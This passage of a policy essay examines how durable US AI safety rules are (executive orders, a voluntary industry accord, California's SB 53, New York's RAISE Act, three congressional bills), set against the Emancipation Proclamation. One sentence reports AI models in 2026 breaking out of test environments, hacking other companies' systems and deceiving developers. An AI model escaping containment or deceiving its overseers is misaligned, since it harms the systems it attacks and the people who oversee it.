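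That month, officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. Mayer Brown describes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, that complied and called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. No legal instrument required OpenAI to agree, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market with one letter, which must have made the request harder to refuse. Ropes & Gray had warned that the voluntary framework could "harden into de facto compliance expectations", and pressure from actions like the export letter may be one way that could happen.

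This makes it hard to say how far the June order binds anyone. Its text requires nothing of developers, but a developer that stays out has to consider what else the government might do. That pressure depends entirely on who is in office, and a new Commerce Secretary known to dislike export letters would remove much of it without revoking anything.

### A new word and a "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The same day he announced a safety accord with AI companies. The accord is a separate document, though reports often treated the two as one.

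A President can tell his own officials which words to use, but he can't change the terms in a statute. Congress defined "artificial intelligence" in a 2020 statute, and Biden's order borrowed that definition. A company's legal duties still depend on the definition wherever a statute uses it. A successor could restore the old term in a day, though changing the forms and office names back would take longer.

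The accord covers safety more directly. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls on frontier models, as well as internal monitoring and independent audits, and reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

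The signers are easy to confuse with the executives who met Trump beforehand. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names six of those executives: Musk, now representing SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. That matches Mascellino's total, but TechSpot was listing people at a meeting and did not present its list as complete. Nvidia mainly makes chips, so it would be a slightly surprising signer of promises about frontier models.

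Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026), which quotes *The Guardian*, said "it's almost like a constitution in a way". Legally, it is nothing like a constitution, and "morally binding" is not a legal category. The accord was a voluntary promise, not an executive order, and the President's signature did not make it a regulation.

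The accord of 2026 closely resembles the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the Biden White House in July 2023, three months before order 14110. Those commitments included testing their models before release. Trump had no need to revoke them in 2025, because they were the companies' promises and did not depend on a presidential order. The accord has the same small advantage, since a new President could ignore it but couldn't cancel the companies' promises. The companies could drop them at any time, however, and a successor who cared about the accord would have no contract or rule to enforce.

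One legal way to enforce the commitments may be through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices and has long treated a company's broken public promises as deceptive, most often over privacy. If a signer told its customers that independent auditors checked its models when they did not, the Commission could bring a case. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers in a way that mattered to them, which is easier for a specific statement about audits than for a general commitment to board oversight.

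## Ways to make AI safety rules outlast an administration

Other kinds of safety rule are harder to drop than the September accord. The table lists the main kinds from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Form | Who can undo it | How | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | It announces a change, or just stops | A day |
| Testing agreement with CAISI | The company or the government | Either one withdraws | Days or weeks |
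| Government contract | Mainly the government | It cancels and pays the contractor's costs | Days or weeks |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress if the rule is recent | Public notice and comment, or a resolution of Congress | A year or more for the agency, weeks for Congress |
| State law | The state, or Congress | A state repeal, or a federal statute that overrides it | Months for the state, usually years for Congress |
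| Federal statute | Congress and the President | A new statute, which usually needs 60 of the 100 senators | Usually years, if at all |
| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 of the 50 states | Another amendment | Under ten months, the only time it has happened |

A President acting alone can cancel a contract or a testing agreement and tell a department to start repealing a rule, but can't repeal a state law, a federal statute or a constitutional amendment.

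### Pledges, contracts and agency rules

Pledges cover only the companies that make them. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California Senator Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but thought only legislation could make every company accept them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups similarly told Senate leaders that month that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The White House has since tried to make the promises more concrete. Its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If that deadline rests only on the accord, a company could miss it without breaking the law.

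A contract is firmer than an executive order because courts will enforce it against both the government and the company, even after an election. But most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience. CAISI's testing agreements are weaker still. No statute authorizes CAISI, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* notes that it has no funding without congressional approval.

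Agencies have to go through the slow public process to repeal a rule, but under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate. The agency may not then issue a similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. In early 2017, Congress and President Trump cancelled 14 rules from the end of the Obama administration this way. If Biden's Commerce Department had finished its rule on quarterly AI reports just before he left office, it might have made things worse, because the next Congress could have cancelled the rule within weeks and blocked any later administration from reviving it.

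Agency rules are also easier to challenge in court than they used to be. Since 2024, judges have decided for themselves whether a statute authorizes a rule, instead of deferring to any reasonable reading by the agency. This would be a problem for AI rules that rest on a 1950 law about defence production.

### Statutes and amendments

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, shows how hard it is to repeal a statute. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress and had promised repeal for seven years. They used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but still fell one vote short.

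The same obstacles make it hard to pass a statute in the first place. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected none of three AI bills in their chamber to move. Two House members turned a draft into a formal bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called fast for Congress on any subject.

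A constitutional amendment would be the most durable form, but any 13 states could block it, and it could still be repealed if the public stopped supporting it. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the sale of alcohol, is the only one ever repealed. It was ratified in 1919, and by the early 1930s so many people were ignoring it that its repeal took less than ten months.

### California and New York

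No federal law sets safety duties for frontier developers, but laws in two large states do. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then focused less on making developers liable for harm and more on making them publish information. Newsom signed the result, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

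California's SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Every covered company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

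In effect, SB 53 turns a pledge into a legal duty, because a company that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then amended it to bring it closer to SB 53, but it is still somewhat stricter. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

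A future President who dislikes state AI safety laws cannot revoke them or order state officials to stop enforcing them, because those officials don't work for the President. The laws also affect companies' practices outside their own states, since a company is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and another for everyone else.

### The December 2025 order against state laws

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption). An executive order cannot override state law by itself, and Congress has given the President no power to cancel state AI laws. In 2025, Congress itself considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described a version that would have required states to comply to receive certain broadband grants. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

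On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that sought much the same result without Congress. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some of the same broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws directly.

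The order seems to have achieved little against the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week. The federal government had more success against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against that law, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower one. Colorado's politicians had already been trying to rewrite the law for a year, so the order only partly explains the change.

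In June, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) still counted three state laws on frontier developers that a new federal bill might override. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill to override state AI laws. The negotiators probably would not have needed such a bill if the order had worked.

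The legal case against SB 53 and the RAISE Act doesn't look strong. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. That ruling weakens the argument that a single state should not regulate a national industry. Companies may do better by arguing that a state violates their freedom of speech when it makes them publish safety plans. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. But judges are usually more tolerant of laws that require factual disclosures about a product, and safety reports are closer to that kind of disclosure.

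### Three bills in Congress

A federal statute would bind developers in every state and survive a change of President. By December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
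| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block models | The government can block dangerous ones | Developers need approval before any release | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and can issue emergency orders |
| When it starts | No date reported | No date reported | Emergency powers almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |
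| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act began in June as the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. They introduced a shorter bill in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as still before House committees. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, says a developer that received an emergency order under the July bill could ask for a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

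Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They may be thinking of episodes like Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. If so, companies might prefer a statute, because they would at least know in advance that they needed approval and whom to ask.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan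 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

The 18-month wait is a problem for durability as well as safety. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, four months before the next President takes office. Any regulations the Commerce Department finished that autumn would be recent enough for the next Congress to cancel under the Congressional Review Act.

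None of the three is likely to become law soon. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Democrats will control the new Congress, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. The sponsors are newly willing to leave stronger state laws alone. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk.

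### How a statute can fail

Congress can withhold money from a body even if a statute created it, as it withheld money from Roosevelt's fair employment committee. The Great American AI Act would have put CAISI in statute and authorized $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. But an authorization only permits a later spending bill to provide the money, and that bill might provide less or nothing. Funding matters a great deal for a law that requires companies to pass a government test before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one such proposal, wrote that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed regulator would have to either delay every release or approve models without adequate testing, and companies would press hard for quick approval.

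Congress can also disable a statute without repealing it. Months after Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, they used a tax bill to cut the penalty for not having health insurance to zero. The law still required people to have insurance, but it no longer penalized those who didn't.

Sometimes an agency never puts a statute fully into effect. In 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but the duty would begin only after an agency defined who and what it covered. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline. A President who opposed an AI statute could have his officials delay in the same way, or not bring cases against violators.

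The best protection against this is probably to let people outside the administration enforce the law. Under the June draft, a state attorney general could have asked a court to act when an outside verifier found a model too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. The liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would work similarly, since a company could sue over damage an AI agent did to its systems, no matter who was President.

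A weak statute can also leave the country with less protection than it had before. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Had it passed with its limits on state law, it would have closed off both other federal powers and new state rules, and protection would have depended on one cabinet secretary's willingness to act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, similarly argued that a draft Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers could forestall stronger regulation later.

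### Whether to lock rules in

Even people who want strict rules have reasons not to make them too permanent, because technical thresholds go out of date quickly. Biden's order, SB 53 and the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Better training methods and distillation let developers build dangerous models with less computation than that, and as chips get cheaper the threshold will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

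Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as an injury, while the June federal draft did not. In 2026, only a year after California's legislators wrote their definition, AI models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Under the state definitions, a developer might not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that pointed to a larger danger.

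A democratic objection to making AI safety rules outlast an administration is that voters who elect a President to change AI policy might reasonably expect it to change. Thomas Jefferson made a broader version of this objection in 1789, when he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every law should lapse after 19 years. The objection is strong against a constitutional amendment but weaker against a statute, because a statute only stops the President from changing the policy alone, and the same voters also elect Congress.

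A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, is the simplest way to meet these objections. The June draft would have ended CAISI's authority after three years. Madison replied to Jefferson that people could not plan around laws that kept expiring, and recent experience supports him. A 2015 law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks had wide support, but it lapsed on 30 September 2025 during a budget fight in Congress. Congress then revived it only temporarily. For AI, a sunset clause seems better suited to an override of state laws, where a lapse would restore the states' powers, than to a safety agency, where a lapse would leave nothing in its place.

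Lawmakers can also arrange for someone to update the numbers. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, and Senator Blackburn's office has proposed a similar annual review by the White House science office. In both cases, legislators would still have to pass the changes. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission change the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, which the act sets at 10²⁵ operations.

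A statute can fix the duties and leave the details to an agency. Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verifiers, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". The Foundation for American Innovation also wants Congress to keep detailed technical standards out of the statute. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the June draft would have required developers to publish safety plans, follow them and submit to audits, while letting the Commerce Secretary set minimum quality standards by rule. A later President could have changed the standards through the usual public process, but could not have abolished the audits.

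A legal duty to audit AI models may not be enough, because a President who wanted to end the audits could tell the Commerce Department to raise the threshold until no model reached it. Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. Since 1987, it has allowed the Energy Department to tighten efficiency standards for household appliances but not to loosen them. Copying that rule for AI would protect the standards from a hostile administration, but it would also make overly strict early standards permanent unless Congress changed them. It would probably be better to let the agency move a threshold in either direction, but require it to publish evidence that any models it exempts are safe.

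## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who want lasting AI rules could take emancipation as a model. Their argument would go roughly like this:

1. In an emergency, a President can act before Congress does.
2. Once the emergency is over, the legal standing of his act is doubtful.
3. The Thirteenth Amendment removed that doubt for emancipation.
4. Presidential orders on AI safety are just as doubtful.
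5. So AI safety needs a similar cure, meaning a law that a later President cannot revoke.

Nobody seems to have published this argument, though several writers have compared AI orders with other wartime measures.

The lawyer Thomas Geoghegan came closest in May 2023, in The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*. He thought the President could use his war powers to put government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The directors would have no vote but could read every internal document about AI development. The order could expire after a year unless the President renewed it. Geoghegan likened this to the government's control of atomic research in the Manhattan Project, and argued that it differed from Truman's steel seizure because the companies would keep their property. That distinction is weak, because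 Truman also left the steel companies owning their mills, and his officials asked the companies' presidents to keep running them.

Geoghegan added that in a true emergency the President could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. Taney had ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. But Congress authorized the suspension in March 1863, so here too Lincoln got his authority after he acted.

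Others have used wartime comparisons to criticize AI orders. AI for Lawyers' *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order* compares the order against state AI laws to the steel seizure. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* concerns the Genesis Mission, a federal AI platform for science that Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The article objects that the government built the bomb during a war Congress had declared, but Congress has not declared war over AI. In *The Emancipation Proclamation Offers a Hint*, the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar (2025) used the preliminary proclamation to judge a modern order, but that order was about birthright citizenship.

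### Checking the steps

Congress had already freed rebels' slaves who came under Union control, and Lincoln's proclamation went further. Biden had less to build on, since Congress had set no safety rules for frontier models when he signed Executive Order 14110. Still, agencies had finished much of the work he assigned them by the time Trump revoked the order, as The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* noted.

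The claim about emergencies fits AI less well. Lincoln's authority came from the war and would have ended with it. Biden's power to demand reports came from a statute that Congress renews every few years, and his order ended because voters elected another President. The danger from AI has no obvious end date. A President who declared an emergency over it could probably renew the declaration every year, as Presidents have done with Iran.

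The largest problem with the comparison is that the two cases need different cures. Ending slavery took a constitutional amendment because almost everyone thought Congress had no power over slavery inside a state. But few lawyers doubt that Congress's power over interstate commerce covers companies selling AI models across the country, so an ordinary statute would settle whether the government may regulate them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a licensing system would need a statute, partly because of the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive makes decisions of great economic and political importance. The conclusion therefore holds if "a similar cure" means a statute, but goes too far if it means an amendment.

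### Where the two are alike

The two cases are most alike in their doubtful legal authority. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorize parts of Biden's order. Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the matter, and the Supreme Court never ruled on Lincoln's power to issue the Proclamation.

The law on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is also unsettled. The federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), while the appeals court in Washington upheld the other. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant one, because that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels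 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Presidents issuing orders on AI face a trade-off between boldness and legal safety that Chambers describes in the Proclamation. If Lincoln was only continuing what Congress had started, he was probably within his powers but not being very bold. Chambers writes that the Proclamation's value as proof of Lincoln's greatness may be "inversely proportional to its apparent constitutionality". Trump's June 2026 order is legally safe because it requires nothing of developers. Biden's order gave his critics something to challenge by requiring reports from them.

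Both Presidents also left much of the problem alone. Lincoln left out perhaps 800,000 enslaved people, and Trump's June order covers only hacking and only the companies that volunteer. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credits Trump with laying the groundwork for a workable system but criticizes him for not making it mandatory. The Proclamation took practical effect for more people each time the Union army advanced, without Lincoln signing anything else, whereas the June order will cover more companies only if more decide to join. The Atlantic Council's deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, find it easy to imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of joining.

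Lincoln feared that McClellan might undo emancipation if he became president, but McClellan lost the election. Trump did roughly that to Biden's AI order, revoking it on his first day in office.

### Changing a status and directing conduct

Lincoln was trying to change enslaved people's legal status. Presidents use AI orders to tell officials, and occasionally companies, what to do, and those duties last only as long as the order is in effect.

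If McClellan had won and cancelled the Proclamation, a woman Lincoln had freed could have argued in court that she was already free, and a judge would have had to rule on her claim. When Trump revoked order 14110, the developers' duty to report ended and nobody had a comparable claim, since members of the public who felt safer with the reports had no right to them.

AI orders therefore resemble the weaker part of the Proclamation, Lincoln's continuing instructions to the army. Some of the AI orders' results can still last. If a bank gets early access to a model under the June order and uses it to find and repair a flaw in its software, the flaw stays repaired even if a new President cancels the programme. But the repair gives the bank no legal protection against the next model.

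### Enemies and companies

By 1865 Lincoln had about a million soldiers to enforce the Proclamation, and the Supreme Court had let the government treat everyone in the rebel states as an enemy. Slaveholders behind Confederate lines could not ask a federal judge to stop him. AI developers can challenge the government in court, as Anthropic did. A California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

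The criticism matters legally because the First Amendment protects speech, including companies' speech, and may also protect some of what goes into an AI model. Mark and Scher look at a 1990s case in which the government told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The courts sided with Bernstein, treating the source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the version written for machines, and its decision is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher infer from the case that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which people don't read.

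If they are right, the government could probably require companies to get a licence before releasing a model, provided Congress authorized the licences and companies had fair procedures for challenging a refusal. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to convince a court that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

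In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out their models' values. They think a law forcing a company to add political commitments to such a document would probably fail. The government could still require companies to publish the documents, regulate what models do, and refuse to buy models it dislikes. These powers are considerable, but courts can review how a President uses them, a constraint Lincoln mostly did not face.

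The politics also differ. Lincoln wanted to ruin the slaveholders' war effort, whereas recent presidents have wanted American AI companies to beat their Chinese rivals. An administration that needs the companies to succeed will hesitate to use even the powers it has.

### The people who gain

The people Lincoln freed knew that the Proclamation had freed them, and they had strong reason to defend their freedom. Many joined the Union army. Chambers finds it hard to imagine the government re-enslaving men who had fought for the Union, even those whose owners had been loyal. A President who wanted to undo emancipation would have had to find people willing to seize the freed people by force.

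Nobody can identify the people an AI safety order has saved. If a test finds a dangerous flaw and the developer fixes it, the attack that would have followed never happens, and the people it would have harmed never learn they were at risk. The benefit is spread thinly over the whole population, while a few companies bear the costs and know exactly what they are. Such rules are usually easy to repeal, because those who pay for them lobby harder than those who benefit.

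An AI rule could still acquire defenders. Auditors would lose business if Congress abolished audits, and developers that had already paid to comply might not want competitors to avoid the same expense. Large employers came to protect order 11246 in the 1980s in roughly this way. These groups would be defending their income, though, and might switch sides if they could earn more under a weaker rule.

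The freed people's experience shows that a determined group of beneficiaries can't always protect its gains. Southern states took away most black citizens' right to vote in the decades after Reconstruction ended in 1877, despite their resistance and the Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments. Slavery did not return as a legal status, but for generations black Southerners lacked much of the freedom that people had expected from emancipation.

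### Settled ends and changing rules

The country had settled on abolition by the end of 1865. The Thirteenth Amendment's ban on slavery has needed no technical updates since, whereas AI rules do, for the same reasons that it is unwise to lock a computing threshold into law.

Abolition was still unsettled when Lincoln acted. He opened the preliminary proclamation by naming restoring the Union as the object of the war, and he was still proposing gradual emancipation that December. When he signed the final Proclamation, he said he had never felt more certain of doing right, but Emerging Civil War's *Lincoln’s “Second Thoughts” on the Emancipation Proclamation* (2025) describes his earlier doubts. The war, and the part black soldiers played in it, did much to settle the question over the next three years.

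The country has not reached that point with AI. Biden and Trump defined a dangerous model differently. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports no consensus on what risk management open-weight models need. Mark and Scher fear that an agency following normal procedures could not keep up with the technology. An amendment written now would probably lock in the wrong rules.

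The Thirteenth Amendment may be more useful as a model of drafting. Section 1 states the goal and section 2 lets Congress choose how to enforce it, so Congress could write new laws as the forms of forced labour changed. An AI statute could similarly set a duty to show that a model is safe before release and let a regulator decide what counts as evidence. This would work only if people agreed on the duty, which so far they don't.

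### Developers in other countries

Emancipation could succeed in one country at a time. Slavery lasted in Cuba and Brazil for more than 20 years after the Thirteenth Amendment. That was a terrible wrong to the people held there, but it did not make anyone in Georgia less free.

One country can't make AI safe on its own, at least for the worst risks. A model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers endangers patients in Ohio whether its developer is in California or Hangzhou. DeBlanc-Knowles and colleagues point out that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran operate outside the June order's voluntary framework and can keep using open frontier models. China has its own controls, including compulsory safety evaluations before release, but its regulators also use them to enforce political conformity.

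Geoghegan was optimistic about this in 2023. He expected the European Union to follow an American lead. He also expected China's government to restrict AI tightly, because dictatorships dislike anything they cannot control. His expectation about Europe was reasonable, but Chinese companies have since published the weights of some very capable models, and their government has let them. Even a durable American law would leave those models available, so the closest equivalent to the Amendment for AI might have to be a treaty. A President can withdraw from most treaties without asking Congress, so a successor could often abandon it.

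### Preventing something irreversible

An AI order may not need to last, because if a President uses it to prevent one irreversible disaster, the benefit continues after the order is gone. This is probably the best reply to the argument that AI safety needs a durable cure.

Releasing a dangerous model's weights is the obvious example of an action that can't be undone. A company that keeps its weights private can still withdraw the model, change its safeguards or publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that anyone can then copy and modify the model, and that malicious users can remove its safeguards more easily. Lincoln's claim that nobody could retract emancipation was partly a hope, but the same claim is true of published weights.

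Suppose a President orders a company not to publish the weights of a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A successor revokes the order a year later. Three things could have made that year worthwhile:

- Defenders might have used it to prepare, for instance by tightening the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.
- The company might have decided against publishing.
- Congress might have passed a law.

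If none of these happened, the company could publish on the day of the revocation, and the President would only have delayed the danger.

Other developers might also shorten the delay. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and Chinese open models did about as well. So the benefit of a ban lasts until the ban ends or someone else publishes an equally capable model, whichever comes first. If a rival is six months behind, a one-year ban delays access by six months.

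That is an argument for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available. By this measure, most individual releases look harmless, because something similar is already available or soon will be. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large one. If every regulator approves every release on this ground, dangerous open models will become available without anyone having decided to allow them.

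The United States currently has no order of this kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and US government bodies have recognized restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for imposing them. The June order does not provide one. The export letter to Anthropic took two models off the market, but both were closed, so the company could switch them off and on again.

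So a temporary order can have permanent effects, and one that delayed a dangerous release by six months would be worth having, but it wouldn't replace a lasting rule. The Proclamation applied to people who were slaves on a particular day, and it needed to free each of them only once. Developers keep building new models, so a temporary order protects the public only from models that appear while it is in force. Irreversibility also makes any gap between orders more dangerous. A Texan still illegally held as a slave in July 1865 could be free by December, but if a company publishes dangerous weights in the week after a revocation, the next President cannot undo the release.

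### The moral objection

Some readers will find the comparison offensive. In 1860 nearly four million Americans were the legal property of other people, who could whip them and sell their children. Biden's order required some very rich AI companies to write reports. The comparison can seem to trivialize slavery or exaggerate the importance of the reports. It can also seem to cast AI executives as slaveholders, which would be unfair to them and insulting to the people who were enslaved.

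The stakes with AI may be just as high, which is one possible defence of the comparison, but the danger is less certain than the wrong of slavery was. Geoghegan started from a 5 percent chance that AI would exterminate humanity, a figure *The Economist* had taken from a survey of experts, many of whom put the risk at zero. If 5 percent is anywhere near right, the expected loss of life is enormous. But experts dispute the size of the risk, while slavery was a wrong that people were committing every day in plain sight, and nobody needed a forecast to condemn it. Someone can reasonably support strict AI laws without claiming the moral certainty that abolitionists were entitled to.

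The better defence is that the comparison concerns how presidential acts work: where the President got his authority, to whom his act applied, who could undo it, and how later law took it over. Lawyers routinely make such comparisons, applying Jackson's three categories to steel mills, meat plants and passports without suggesting that these matter equally. The political scientist Sidney Milkis, in UVA Today's *Executive Orders Are Old News, But They’re Grabbing New Headlines*, discusses the Proclamation as one executive order among many. Used this way, the comparison does not rank the causes or give an AI rule any of emancipation's moral standing.

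Even the legal comparison has limits, because the moral stakes probably affected how people read the law. To justify the whole Proclamation without the war power, Chambers would have to read the President's duty to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed as a power to carry out the general direction of Congress's legislation, beyond what any statute says. Chambers thinks this reading might seem sensible for emancipation in the Civil War but "might not be so sensible in other contexts". The Proclamation is therefore poor support for a President who wants to take control of an AI company without asking Congress, however good his reasons.
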